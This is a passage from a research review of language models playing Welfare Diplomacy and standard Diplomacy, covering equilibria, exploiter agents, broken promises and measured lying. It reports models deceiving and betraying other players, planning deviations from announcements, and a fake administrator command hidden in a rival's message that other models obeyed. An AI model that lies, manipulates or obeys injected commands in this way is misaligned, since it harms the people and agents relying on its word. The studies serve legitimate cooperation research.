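The length of the game therefore affects which agreements can last. *Welfare Diplomacy* mostly uses ten-year games, while *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses four-year games of the same variant. In a four-year game on the toy board, the vulnerable date would be the second winter.

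### A threat that several players must carry out

Disarming earlier is better for everyone but harder to defend. If the players wait until the last winter, their units are already in place to punish anyone who disarms early. If they agree to disarm in the first winter, a player who cheats by keeping a unit faces an otherwise empty board and has a year's head start. The others must notice, rebuild, and then attack together.

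The punishers have to work together because each has only one home center and can build only one unit there at a time, and a lone unit can't drive out a defender of equal strength. In the proof, some punishers attack, others cut the cheat's support, and others move into empty provinces to block its path. They also push the cheat's units back into home centers, where they can trap them because each unit can leave through only one province. Mukobi and colleagues see this need for coordination as a strength of the game, because players have to cooperate better to reach the better equilibria.

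The punishers can also choose whether to attack the cheat for the rest of the game or forgive it and return to the peace. Forgiving the cheat leaves everyone with more points, but only if the players can rebuild trust.

However, the proof doesn't show that players would want to punish a cheat once the cheating had happened. Each new unit lowers its owner's score by a point every winter it stays on the board. A punisher may recover those points by capturing and keeping one of the cheat's centers, but some punishers may only block or support, and they would be better off leaving the punishment to others. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if carrying out every threat in it would be in the threatening player's own interest. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria don't necessarily meet this standard. A player who expects the others not to punish cheating might therefore cheat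 anyway.

A Nash equilibrium also guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Two players who secretly agreed to keep their armies would have more units than a lone deviator, and fewer players would be left to punish them. The theorem doesn't cover this case, although Diplomacy players are skilled at forming secret alliances.

The toy board also makes punishment easier than on the real map. All its neutral centers border each other, so any player can reach any other within a year. On the real map, a new Turkish army is too far away to help France when Germany takes Paris. Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that the full game has similar equilibria, in which everyone takes neutral centers and then disarms on a schedule, but haven't proved it.

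### Who gets the extra center?

Even players who all want peace may disagree about its terms. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria among which the players have conflicting preferences.

Theorem 2 in *Welfare Diplomacy* constructs an example by adding one player to the toy board without adding a neutral center. Two players, A and B, now border the same neutral center, and only one of them can have it. Suppose everyone disarms in the first winter of a ten-year game. The player who gets the shared center earns two points a year and the other earns one:

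| What happens to the shared center | Points for A | Points for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A takes it | 20 | 10 |
| B takes it | 10 | 20 |
| Neither takes it, and both disarm at once | 10 | 10 |
| Both try to enter every year, and disarm only in the last winter | 1 | 1 |

The first two outcomes are both Pareto-efficient equilibria according to the theorem, except in three-year games, where the first winter is also the vulnerable date. Player A prefers one and player B prefers the other. If neither gives way, their units block each other and each player has one center and one unit, a position worth nothing. B would do far better by conceding the center, but B knows the same is true of A.

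A and B are in identical positions, so they could toss a coin and get 15 points each on average. The real board is less symmetric. Mukobi and colleagues point to the Balkans, where Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy are likely to compete for four neutral centers: Serbia, Romania, Bulgaria and Greece. One division that fits the map gives Austria and Turkey two each, while Russia takes Sweden and Italy takes Tunis. But Russia could reasonably object to leaving Romania, which it borders, to another power.

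The 34 centers also can't be divided equally among seven players. As a benchmark, Mukobi and colleagues wrote a fixed plan in which six players end the first year with five centers and Italy with four, and everyone then disbands all their units. Over ten years, that gives Italy 40 points and the others 50 each. They chose Italy arbitrarily, and each player would prefer that another get the smaller share.

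Players may disagree about what is fair as well as about who should benefit. Stastny and colleagues give an example in which two players must choose the same option or get nothing. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the worse-off player. Nash welfare, the product of the two payoffs, is highest if they toss a coin between the options. The coin toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone.

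All three of these standards are defensible, but two agents that insist on different ones may end up with nothing. Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods that usually produce cooperation can fail for this reason. Agents that could switch between standards cooperated significantly more, but an agent that is more willing to accommodate others is also easier to exploit.

### What experienced players expected

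Mukobi and colleagues posted the rules on Reddit, two Diplomacy websites and several Discord servers, and offered small prizes for the best feedback. Respondents were positive overall but disagreed with the theory about how a game would go. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would make an agreement early and stick to it. They also doubted that disbanding every unit would work.

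Instead, they expected players to start by building up their forces and expanding, much as in standard Diplomacy. In the middle of the game, players would begin to share centers and agree to disarm, and near the end they would disband many units to collect points. They expected alliances to be more stable than usual, but still expected betrayals late in the game. The toy model gives some support to this last prediction, because the only date at which disarming is unsustainable in the model is two years before the end.

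The players thought the rules would favor England, France, Russia and Turkey, and disadvantage Austria and Germany. This is plausible, because Austria and Germany are in the middle of the map and probably need more units to be safe. Each extra unit lowers their score by a point a year. If so, they also have more to gain from an agreement that everyone keeps.

One respondent worried about stalemate lines, defensive positions that no attack can break. A player behind such a line could disband spare units and "farm welfare points for the rest of the game" without talking to anyone. On the real map, unlike the toy board, some players might therefore have peace without trusting their neighbors. If this were common, high scores would be weaker evidence of cooperation.

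Mukobi and colleagues also asked about other rule changes. One would have let players trade Welfare Points directly, which could make bargaining much easier. In the example with the shared center, A could take it and give B five points, leaving both with 15. Other changes would have made later years count for more, or let players give up points to build more units than they had centers. Reactions were mixed, and the designers adopted none of these changes.

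None of the respondents had played Welfare Diplomacy when they gave their opinions, and their instincts came from standard Diplomacy, where disarming almost always leads to defeat. The variant has no community of skilled players to show what good play looks like, and no large collection of human games like the one Meta used to train Cicero. Mukobi and colleagues accept this as a drawback, but they hope for AI systems that can learn to cooperate well from very little human data.

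## Do language models cooperate in Welfare Diplomacy, and can they be exploited?

Some of the best language models of 2023 cooperated in Welfare Diplomacy when copies of one model played all seven powers. GPT-4 divided the neutral centers peacefully and began to disarm in the first winter. But most of the models tested in *Welfare Diplomacy* did no better than players who chose their orders at random, and a single attacker could gain by waiting for the others to disarm. Nobody seems to have repeated the model comparison or the attack with models from 2025 or 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

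### How the models played

Mukobi and colleagues used general-purpose language models without training them for the game. Each turn, a program describes the position to the model in text and converts the model's answer into orders.

The system prompt tells the model which power it plays and explains the scoring. It stresses that the model should try to maximize its own points, not to finish ahead of the others. It also warns that players need some units to defend themselves and enforce agreements, but adds that those with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband some.

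The second part, the user prompt, lists who owns each center, where every unit is and where it can go, each player's points, and the orders from the last three turns. It includes the current turn's messages in full, but earlier messages only as summaries of under 150 words, which a language model writes from the player's point of view.

The model always writes up to 500 words of private reasoning first, then its planned orders, then its messages to the other players. Each turn has three rounds of messages, and only the orders from the last round count. Like Cicero, the model has therefore already planned its orders when it writes a message, but no filter checks that the message fits the plan.

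The six models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2, Llama 2 70B, and GPT-4 base, which is GPT-4 before it was trained to be a helpful assistant. Each played five ten-year games against copies of itself. Most games used over three million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the researchers couldn't afford to run more.

### Most models did no better than random play

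The main score is root Nash welfare. If u₁ to u₇ are the seven players' average Welfare Points per year, it is

(u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

Because the scores are multiplied, one very low score pulls the result down a lot. If six players earn five points a year and the seventh earns half a point, root Nash welfare is 3.6, while the ordinary average is 4.4. If the seventh earns nothing, root Nash welfare is zero.

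The researchers compared the models with two simple policies: one that picks randomly among the possible orders, and their own fixed plan for early disarmament. The plan gives six players five points a year and Italy four, so its root Nash welfare is (5⁶ × 4)^(1/7), or about 4.84, which is the highest possible.

| Who plays all seven powers | Root Nash welfare |
| --- | --- |
| The fixed plan | 4.84 |
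| GPT-4 | highest of the six models, above random play |
| Claude 2.0 | above random play |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 base, Llama 2 70B | no better than random play |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | lowest of the six models |

The paper's abstract is more favorable, saying that agents using state-of-the-art models "attain high social welfare". This is defensible if it means only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The introduction goes further and says that most of the agents attained high welfare, but according to the results section, many did no better than the random policy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) repeats the claim of high welfare without mentioning the random policy.

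A model can score low because it plays badly rather than because it is hostile. Llama 2, for example, captured no neutral centers and then alternated between disbanding many units and building new ones. If all seven players never left their home centers, root Nash welfare would be only about 3.1, even if they disbanded all their units in the first winter.

Mukobi and colleagues tried to measure this separately with a "basic proficiency" score, which averages the share of answers that the program could read, the share of orders that were legal, and the share of centers that somebody owned. Most models scored high, but a player can write legal orders all game without knowing how to play well. An appendix to the paper says that all the models were proficient, but the main text cites the weaker models' lack of proficiency as a reason not to test whether larger models cooperate better.

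GPT-4's games were peaceful. In all five, its players took neutral centers, soon began disbanding units, and never rearmed. They hardly ever entered occupied territory, and in their private reasoning they hardly ever considered attacking anyone. In one game, Austria told Turkey that it planned to move toward Serbia and Bulgaria. Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria gave way at once.

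The designers had expected the Balkans to cause disputes over who gets which center, but GPT-4 mostly avoided these by conceding, so its play hardly tested bargaining.

### An attacker who waits for the others to disarm

To test whether this peace was stable, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter, a player who takes advantage of the others' trust. It works in three stages:

1. It plays as an ordinary GPT-4 player until the other players have ten or fewer units left between them, or until three years have passed, whichever comes first.
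2. It then takes its orders from a program that Anthony and colleagues had trained for standard no-press Diplomacy, and starts capturing centers.
3. Once an exploiter has more than ten centers, or only two years remain, it goes back to playing as GPT-4, so that it disarms and collects points.

The researchers had first tried to do this by instructing language models to exploit the others, but the trained program was much more effective.

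An exploiter has to finish its attack quickly, because keeping an army reduces the points it earns. Suppose a peaceful player has five centers and no units from the winter of 1904 on. It earns 35 points by the end of 1910. An exploiter with as many units as centers earns nothing while it fights. If it has 11 centers by the winter of 1906 and disarms at once, it earns 55 points by the end of 1910, as long as nobody takes the centers back. If it can't disarm until 1909, it earns only 22, which is less than it would have earned by staying peaceful.

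The researchers measured the gain from exploitation as the exploiter's points per year minus the same power's average in the model's five ordinary games. They tried five different powers as the exploiter and reported the largest gain. For pairs of exploiters, they scored each pair by the smaller of the two partners' gains and reported the highest score from five pairs.

A single exploiter could profit. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map but scored lower, because they had to share the captured centers and only the less successful partner's gain counted. The conquest program also wasn't designed to work with a partner. So the lower score doesn't mean that the victims resisted two attackers better than one.

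The error bars on these gains are too narrow, as Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge. They played only one game with each exploiter or pair of exploiters, so the bars reflect only the variation among ordinary games. Reporting the best of five single games also tends to overstate the gain, since the best one was probably a bit lucky.

The models are also hard to compare because every exploiter used GPT-4 in its peaceful stages, even when its victims were copies of a weaker model. An exploiter facing six copies of Claude Instant might beat Claude Instant's usual score partly because GPT-4 is a better player. Only the test against GPT-4 avoids this problem.

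Still, the main finding is probably right. If the exploiter's gain is real, GPT-4's peace was not a Nash equilibrium, and a better attacker might have gained more. As a group, the players did worse, measured by root Nash welfare, when all seven used the exploiter's policy than when all seven were ordinary GPT-4 players.

### How the victims responded

Mukobi and colleagues published some of the private reasoning and messages of GPT-4 players that faced exploiters in two games. They chose games in which the exploiters did especially well, so these defeats are unusually bad. The excerpts show three separate failures.

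Some victims didn't recognize that they were under attack. In one game, Germany, the exploiter, had captured one of England's home centers by the spring of 1905, and England had no units left. England still wrote in its private reasoning that it was heartening that all the powers, including Germany, were upholding their non-aggression pacts. In the other game, Russia captured every Turkish center. Turkey then wrote that it had "maximized my welfare points" by disbanding its units, and that it was optimistic about everyone's commitment to peace.

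Others noticed the danger but didn't defend themselves. After Germany had taken centers from both England and France, Austria wrote that Germany's aggression was worrying and that disbanding Austria's only unit would leave it open to attack. It disbanded the unit anyway. This gained Austria one point a year, but losing a center takes away one point a year, so a unit that protects even two centers is well worth keeping.

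The victims also failed to organize a joint response. In the game where France and Russia were the two exploiters, Germany noted in its reasoning that both were moving aggressively, but expected its alliances to provide enough support if they attacked. Germany then left Munich empty and ordered its units to hold, and France took Munich. Germany didn't ask its allies for help on later turns either. Just after Russia drove Austria out of Budapest, Austria wrote to Russia that they could continue their peaceful coexistence.

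Fixing only one of these failures might not be enough. A player who sees an attack coming may be too weak to stop it alone, which is why the peaceful equilibria on the toy board depend on several players punishing a cheater together. Players also have to rearm in time. In the spring of 1905, France had one army left and could not build more until winter. Its last good chance to rearm had been the previous winter, when Germany had already captured an English center.

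It is less clear why GPT-4 was so trusting. The instructions can't fully explain it, since they included advice to be realistic and a warning that the model would need some military power. The summaries may have contributed. In the paper's example of a full prompt, the summaries of seven earlier turns mostly describe players assuring each other that they are committed to peace. Orders are removed from the prompt after three turns, so a player's reassurances could stay there longer than its orders to attack. Nobody has tested whether this made the models easier to exploit.

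### Fewer stolen centers, but for which reason?

*Welfare Diplomacy* also compares GPT-4's behavior in the variant and the standard game. The researchers measured conflict by counting "stolen" centers, meaning those taken from another player rather than captured while neutral. Players stole far more centers in standard Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy, in games of various lengths.

A center that one player willingly gives to another also counts as stolen, though the researchers say this didn't seem to happen in practice. They also counted conflicts, in which several units try to enter the same province, but this count includes accidents between a player's own units.

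The comparison supports the designers' claim that the new rules encourage less fighting, but it doesn't show which part of the change mattered. Players who have disbanded units can capture fewer centers even if they want to. The prompt also changed. Only the Welfare Diplomacy players read that points stand for investment in their citizens' welfare, or that they might benefit from disarming.

GPT-4 also seems to have been fairly peaceful whatever the rules. In the few standard games the researchers examined, its players fought much less than human players typically do, although they sometimes planned attacks and misled each other. *Democratizing Diplomacy* later tested newer models in the standard game.

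Mukobi and colleagues also tested 11 changes to the prompt, such as removing the private reasoning, putting orders after messages, or leaving out the summaries of earlier messages. One of these changes could have helped to separate the effect of the wording from that of the rules. It renamed Welfare Points "Oppression Points" and described them as investment in oppressing and controlling citizens. If GPT-4 disarmed mainly because "welfare" sounds good, it should disarm less with this prompt.

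To save money, the researchers tried the full set of prompt changes only on Claude Instant, the weakest of the six models. Some changes raised its welfare, perhaps because a shorter prompt was less confusing, but never to the level of random play. Others made its play less competent or led to more conflicts. In a smaller set of tests on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, changing the prompt either made no difference or lowered welfare. This suggests that the original prompt suited the stronger models fairly well, but it doesn't explain why they were peaceful.

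### Do more messages help?

Mukobi and colleagues also varied the number of message rounds per turn. Root Nash welfare was much lower when players could send no messages, and it tended to rise with more rounds. Basic proficiency barely changed and, if anything, was slightly higher with fewer messages. Players without messages could still write legal orders, but they cooperated less well.

The researchers set the number of rounds, which makes this better evidence than a finding that players who talk more do better. But each extra round also gives the model another chance to reason privately and revise its orders, and some of the benefit might come from that. One could test this by running every game with the same number of rounds but delivering the players' messages in only some games.

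The experiment also doesn't show what the messages contributed. They might have helped players agree on who would get Bulgaria, or just reminded everyone to be peaceful. Because all the players were copies of one model, it also doesn't show whether talking helps a player deal with someone who lies.

In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, played four-year games with five message rounds per turn. Nash welfare was higher when they could talk normally than when they could send no messages or when their messages contained only a greeting, the date and a random number.

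The comparison with random messages may not be good evidence that content matters. The study reports using the random policy from *Welfare Diplomacy*, which also picked its orders at random. If the players did this here too, random orders could explain their lower scores. The games without messages are therefore the safer comparison.

The study mainly tested machine translation, so in some games three of the powers used a different language from the other four. Bad translations affected how well players coordinated their moves more than they affected total welfare. In 46 messages, the translation turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more of these errors tended to have more conflicts (a correlation of 0.34) but only slightly lower welfare. To stay peaceful, players may have needed only a rough idea of what the others meant, though this is a correlation and the error was rare.

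The paper's sample game shows more concrete bargaining than GPT-4's polite exchanges. Austria and Turkey agreed that Austria would take Serbia and Romania, while Turkey took Bulgaria and Greece. They then froze their border and each promised to stay at three units for the winter. They kept the agreement, but Turkey gained less than it should have because it was careless with the rules. It entered Bulgaria in spring and left for Greece in fall, so it never captured Bulgaria.

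### What about newer models?

The 2026 study shows that at least one newer model can play Welfare Diplomacy peacefully with copies of itself. But it doesn't compare different models as players, and it includes no attempts to exploit them.

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also used the prompts from *Welfare Diplomacy*. It tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V2.5, on six strategy games. The models played against either GPT-4o-mini or simpler built-in programs, so the tests relied less on models playing copies of themselves. But the main results combine scores from several games, so they don't rank the models on cooperation in Welfare Diplomacy.

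In one example, a model playing Turkey disbanded units in 1901 and 1902, when relations were friendly. By 1904, the other powers had stopped negotiating and were building units, but Turkey still planned to disband more in 1905. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't remember or use what had changed. The model apparently didn't reconsider the risk it was taking. But Turkey's score kept rising, reaching six points by the end of 1905, so the example doesn't show that the risk turned out badly.

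Current models' behavior in Welfare Diplomacy is hard to predict from results in other games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post about the CoopEval experiments, says that recent models mostly defect. *The Multi-Agent Minefield* reports that models cooperated 44% of the time in scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 25% for random choices. Claude 4.5 models were best at choosing what was good for the whole group, but more capable models weren't always more cooperative.

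In another simulation, which tests sustainable cooperation in a society of models, van Erven et al., in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Stronger models might therefore notice an exploiter sooner, and they might also be more willing to exploit others.

### Copies of one model, and mixed groups

A model's score against copies of itself is a poor guide to how it would do in a mixed group. In the earlier example with England and France, a model that always keeps its promises gains one center per turn against a copy, but loses one to a player who breaks promises. A more careful model might keep its promises only to players who have kept theirs. It would also gain one center per turn against a copy, so the two models would get the same score in games against copies.

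*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, and calls an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner isn't cooperating. An agent could get a score as high as GPT-4's whether or not it was robust in this sense, and only the test with the exploiter showed how little GPT-4 responded to such evidence.

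Games between copies of one model can also give a misleading picture of how well it bargains. Suppose one model always gives way when another player wants the same center, and a second model never does. Copies of the first will settle their disputes quickly, while copies of the second may block each other for years. The first model therefore scores much higher on root Nash welfare, even though the second would get every center they both want if the two played each other.

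Copies of the same model may also be more predictable to each other than different models are. They tend to interpret a proposal the same way and to treat similar conditions as safe for disarming. Two different models could both aim for peace and still fail to agree on a schedule for disarming. DORA had a related problem in standard Diplomacy, where it did poorly even against another version of itself.

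Having seven players makes a mixed group riskier still. Suppose seven different models each have an independent 10% chance of attacking the others at some point in a game. All seven will then stay peaceful in only 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of games. A model that never attacks would always have peaceful games against copies of itself, but would face an attacker in about 47% of games with six such models.

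*GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives some idea of what is lost when different models play each other in simpler two-player games. They reached the best outcome for the pair 6 percentage points less often, on average, than when each played itself, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. Each game had only one turn, so the size of the effect could be quite different over ten years of negotiation.

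Mukobi and colleagues recommend testing models against a range of different agents as well as copies of themselves. For Welfare Diplomacy, this would mean mixing models in the same game, changing which powers they play, and reporting each model's points alongside the group's root Nash welfare. A fairly good group score could otherwise hide that the most trusting model did worst.

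## How do general-purpose language models negotiate and betray in standard Diplomacy?

In standard Diplomacy, general-purpose language models readily make deals and often fail to carry them out. In a 2025 experiment, four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. It is much less clear how many of the broken promises were lies, because a model can also break a promise by forgetting it or by writing an illegal order.

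These models have no special training for the game and play without anything like Cicero's planner or message filters. Each one reads a description of the board, writes messages to the other players, and then writes its own orders.

### Playing from a text description

Most of the detailed evidence comes from *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which Alexander Duffy and colleagues posted in August 2025 and published at the AAAI conference in March 2026. It describes a *harness*, a program that connects any language model to the game. It tests no model newer than the summer of 2025.

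The harness turns the board into text. For each province the model holds, the text lists the neighboring provinces, the closest foreign units, and the closest supply centers the model doesn't own, with a route to each. The routes account for the different provinces that armies and fleets can enter. The text also lists every player's units and centers, recent orders, and the moves available to the model's units.

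A language model retains no information between calls, so the harness stores a memory for it. This memory includes a private diary, a list of goals, and a rating of every other player on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

In the main experiments, each turn has three rounds of negotiation. All seven players write at the same time, either privately or to everyone. Each model then summarizes the talks, notes which agreed moves it means to carry out, and updates its ratings. The instructions warn that it won't see the full conversation again when it writes its orders, so a promise left out of the summary may be lost. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or writes something unusable, the harness tries again and, if that fails, orders the unit to hold.

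Full games are expensive and their results vary a lot, so the researchers also used *critical state analysis*. They saved one important position, changed one thing (such as a paragraph of the instructions), and replayed that single turn 30 to 120 times. This takes about one eightieth as much text as the same number of full games. It measures immediate effects well, but it can't show whether the victim of a lie takes revenge three game years later.

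### Which models played best?

To compare models, the researchers had each one play France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open-weight model from Mistral. Games ended by 1925. The score was

score = last year alive + centers held that year + (for a winner) years left until 1925

The published scores make sense only if 1900 counts as year zero. France then gets 25 + 10 = 35 for surviving to 1925 with ten centers, and 25 + 18 + 10 = 53 for winning in 1915 with 18 centers.

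| Model playing France | Score |
| --- | --- |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A (Cohere) | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
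| Mistral-Small 3.2 (Mistral) | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The top six models' scores are too close to rank them. A France that only kept its three home centers until 1925 would score 28, so the weakest models barely expanded on average. Scores correlate at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that are better in general therefore tend to play better Diplomacy, at least against six copies of a weak player.

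o3 was unusual in that other players continued to rate it fairly well even when it had a large army. Kimi-K2 scored almost as high but was much less popular. The researchers suspected that good relationships were holding o3 back, by making it reluctant to take centers from its friends. They therefore had both models play without messages. o3 then beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points (p = 0.79) in games with messages.

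This fits the *SPIN-Bench* result in which o1 did worse when it could negotiate. But the evidence is weaker than the two p-values make it seem. The lead shrank by about 2.5 points, which could easily be chance, because the standard error of that difference, calculated from the p-values, is about 2.8.

### Persuading players who are already enemies

For the persuasion experiment, the researchers set up a position in the spring of 1920 in which all six other powers rated Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one turn of negotiation to improve these ratings using an assigned method: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a "jailbreak". The jailbreak was a fake administrator command inside an ordinary message, ordering the recipient to obey Turkey and answer "Yes, my liege."

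DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini each played Turkey in 20 trials per persuasion method, with Mistral-Small playing all the other powers. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness hardly worked. Lies and apologies worked much better, with lies succeeding 11% of the time. The fake command succeeded 31% of the time and moved the ratings more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. GPT-4.1-mini had almost no effect without it.

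*Democratizing Diplomacy* treats this as a worrying sign that AI systems can manipulate each other. That seems right for the fake command, since obeying text in a rival's letter is a weakness that has little to do with Diplomacy. The result for lies is less informative, because any improvement in rating counted as a success, even from "enemy" to "unfriendly". The experiment also measured ratings rather than orders, so we don't know whether any player called off an attack. A model instructed to apologize is also not obviously more sincere than one instructed to lie.

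All the targets were copies of one small model. GPT-4 was also very trusting in Welfare Diplomacy in 2023, but neither result shows how easily a lie would deceive the best models of 2026.

### Instructions that make models attack

Left alone, weaker models mostly sat still. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote the instructions three times to make models more aggressive:

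| Instructions | Mistral-Small's hold orders |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 58.9% |
| Support your own attacks first, and allies' moves second | 45.8% |
| Nearly every hold is wasted, and even failed attacks are useful | 40.8% |
| Holding never wins, and the model must list the centers it will capture | 24.1% |

The last version of the prompt described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". With this version, Devstral-Small, playing as France, captured nearly twice as many centers as before and won nine games out of ten, up from three. Ten games is a small sample, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

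A few paragraphs of instructions changed a model's results about as much as replacing it with a much better model might have. The researchers report how the instructions affected orders and wins, but not how they affected promises. A player that must name the centers it is about to take would probably betray others more often, especially when its instructions rank allies second.

Even the original instructions weren't neutral. The standard version gives "world domination" as the goal and tells the model to expand aggressively, although the paper describes the instructions as minimal, to avoid biasing the models. A model that broke promises under these instructions may have been following its interpretation of what the user wanted.

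Other changes made models more competent rather than more aggressive. In replays of a single turn, Devstral-Small wrote more successful orders when given a short list of its possible moves, or an explanation of support orders with 12 examples. It also did better when the harness left out the record of past orders, which the model had tended to copy.

### How often did models break their promises?

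The researchers tracked promises in eight games each for Kimi-K2, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small, again playing France. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into four kinds. Another compared each promise with the orders that followed in the same turn. The table shows the share of each kind that the model broke:

| | Non-aggression or protection | Staying out of a conflict | Joint attack | Support |
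| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. Part of this gap comes from the kinds of promises they made. Promises of joint attacks, which every model usually failed to carry out, made up nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises and a quarter of Gemini's. If Kimi-K2 had made Gemini's mix of promises and broken each kind at its actual rate, it would still have broken about 48%, so the difference in mix explains only about 3 points of the 16-point gap.

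Better players didn't break more promises in this small group. Kimi-K2 and Gemini scored nearly the same when playing as France, but one broke the most promises and the other the fewest. The researchers also found no clear relationship between model size and broken promises, though four models are hardly enough to show one.

The paper calls these figures "betrayal rates", which is misleading, because a broken promise of support isn't necessarily a betrayal.

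The researchers think the pattern is strategic, and that models promise to stay out of conflicts because doing so gives up little, then break the promises that would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise to stay out of a fight by doing nothing, while keeping a promise of support requires writing exactly the right order. Even without a strategy, Mistral-Small would keep most of its neutrality promises and break most of its promises of support, because it held its units more than half the time under the original instructions.

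### When a bad order looks like a broken promise

Even if England intends to keep its promise to support a French attack from Marseilles on Burgundy, several things can go wrong in a harness like this one.

England may write an invalid order. If its second attempt is also invalid, the English army holds. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and the researchers describe the models' support orders as rare and frequently invalid.

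The model playing England may also not realize which support orders are possible. Its list of possible orders includes support for its own units but not for other players' units, so it has to work those orders out from the map. Promises to support an ally's units, which matter most to an alliance, are therefore the hardest to keep.

The description of the board can also be wrong. The paper's example description for an Italian army in Venice lists Tyrolia as an unowned supply center, though Tyrolia has no supply center. The mistake may be in the illustration rather than the program, but a model that received this text could send the army to capture Tyrolia instead of giving an ally the help it had promised.

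Finally, France may change its own move, which wastes England's support even though England kept its word. Across the models tested, only about half of the orders supporting a move succeeded, partly because support was wasted in this way.

The GPT-4o judge had little chance to recognize promises broken by mistake. Its instructions count "failure to act" as a broken promise and let it label the reason as pressure, opportunism, long-term strategy or chaos, but not as a mistake. The other judge's instructions also count phrases like "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible promises. If France suggests a joint attack and Italy turns it down, the judges might record a broken promise when France sensibly doesn't attack.

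Three GPT-4o judges agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages. Corrected for chance, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the judges differed only in how random their answers were, so this measures GPT-4o's consistency rather than its accuracy. In the games between people and Cicero, experts rejected about half of the cases that a program had flagged as broken promises.

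Models broke about 70% of their promises of support. Invalid orders probably don't account for all of these failures, unless orders to support other players were invalid far more often than average. Some promises were probably broken because the model forgot, changed its plans or acted in bad faith, but the published rates don't separate these causes.

### Counting lies from private plans

Logged reasoning can help separate these cases, provided the model writes down its plan before it makes the promise. If England tells France that it will support the attack on Burgundy, the possibilities include:

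| England's private plan before the message | What England's army does | Lie? | Broken promise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support France | Supports France | No | No |
| Support France | Holds, after an invalid order | No | Yes |
| Support France | Attacks Paris | No | Yes |
| Attack Paris | Attacks Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Attack Paris | Supports France | Yes | No |

Only a plan written before the message shows whether England had already decided to attack Paris when it made its promise. The models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* write their summaries after the talks, so the summaries can't show this.

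*When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, uses the stricter order, in which a model states a private plan, then makes a public announcement, then acts. The paper tests three frontier models in six repeated games of ten rounds each. One is the Diner's Dilemma, in which people who split a restaurant bill equally are each tempted to order something expensive. Another is El Farol, in which going to a bar is fun only if it isn't too crowded.

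Models usually planned their deviations from what they had announced. In the conditions with the most deception, they had already written over 90% of these deviations into their private plans. The share was at least 96% for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick in the two games above. These planned deviations are lies in the strict sense, insofar as a written plan shows what a model intends. When the only choice is whether to go to a bar, a mistake is also a much less likely explanation than it is in Diplomacy.

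But how much a model lied depended heavily on which game it was playing. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost always do something other than what it announced in another, so it is risky to call any model honest or deceptive based on Diplomacy alone.

Shi and colleagues also mixed different models in the same game. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding, which led to large payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. If something similar happens in Diplomacy, a model may lose because it treats promises as more binding than its opponent does, even if it is no worse at planning moves.

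### Kimi-K2 as bully and as victim

Two episodes from *Democratizing Diplomacy* show why the timing of private notes matters. In the fall of 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Devstral-Small, playing Italy, with war unless it pulled back two armies. In return, France offered to move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany and "discuss" a demilitarized zone in the Alps.

Italy did everything France asked, but France invaded in the spring of 1908. France wrote in its diary that its army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy and should move to Rome.

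The researchers call this a betrayal, which is fair if Italy's compliance amounted to an agreement. It is harder to show that France lied, because France promised only a move and a discussion in the ultimatum. The move was hardly a concession, since it put a French army next to Rome. The diary entry explains the 1908 attack but doesn't show what France had planned in 1906.

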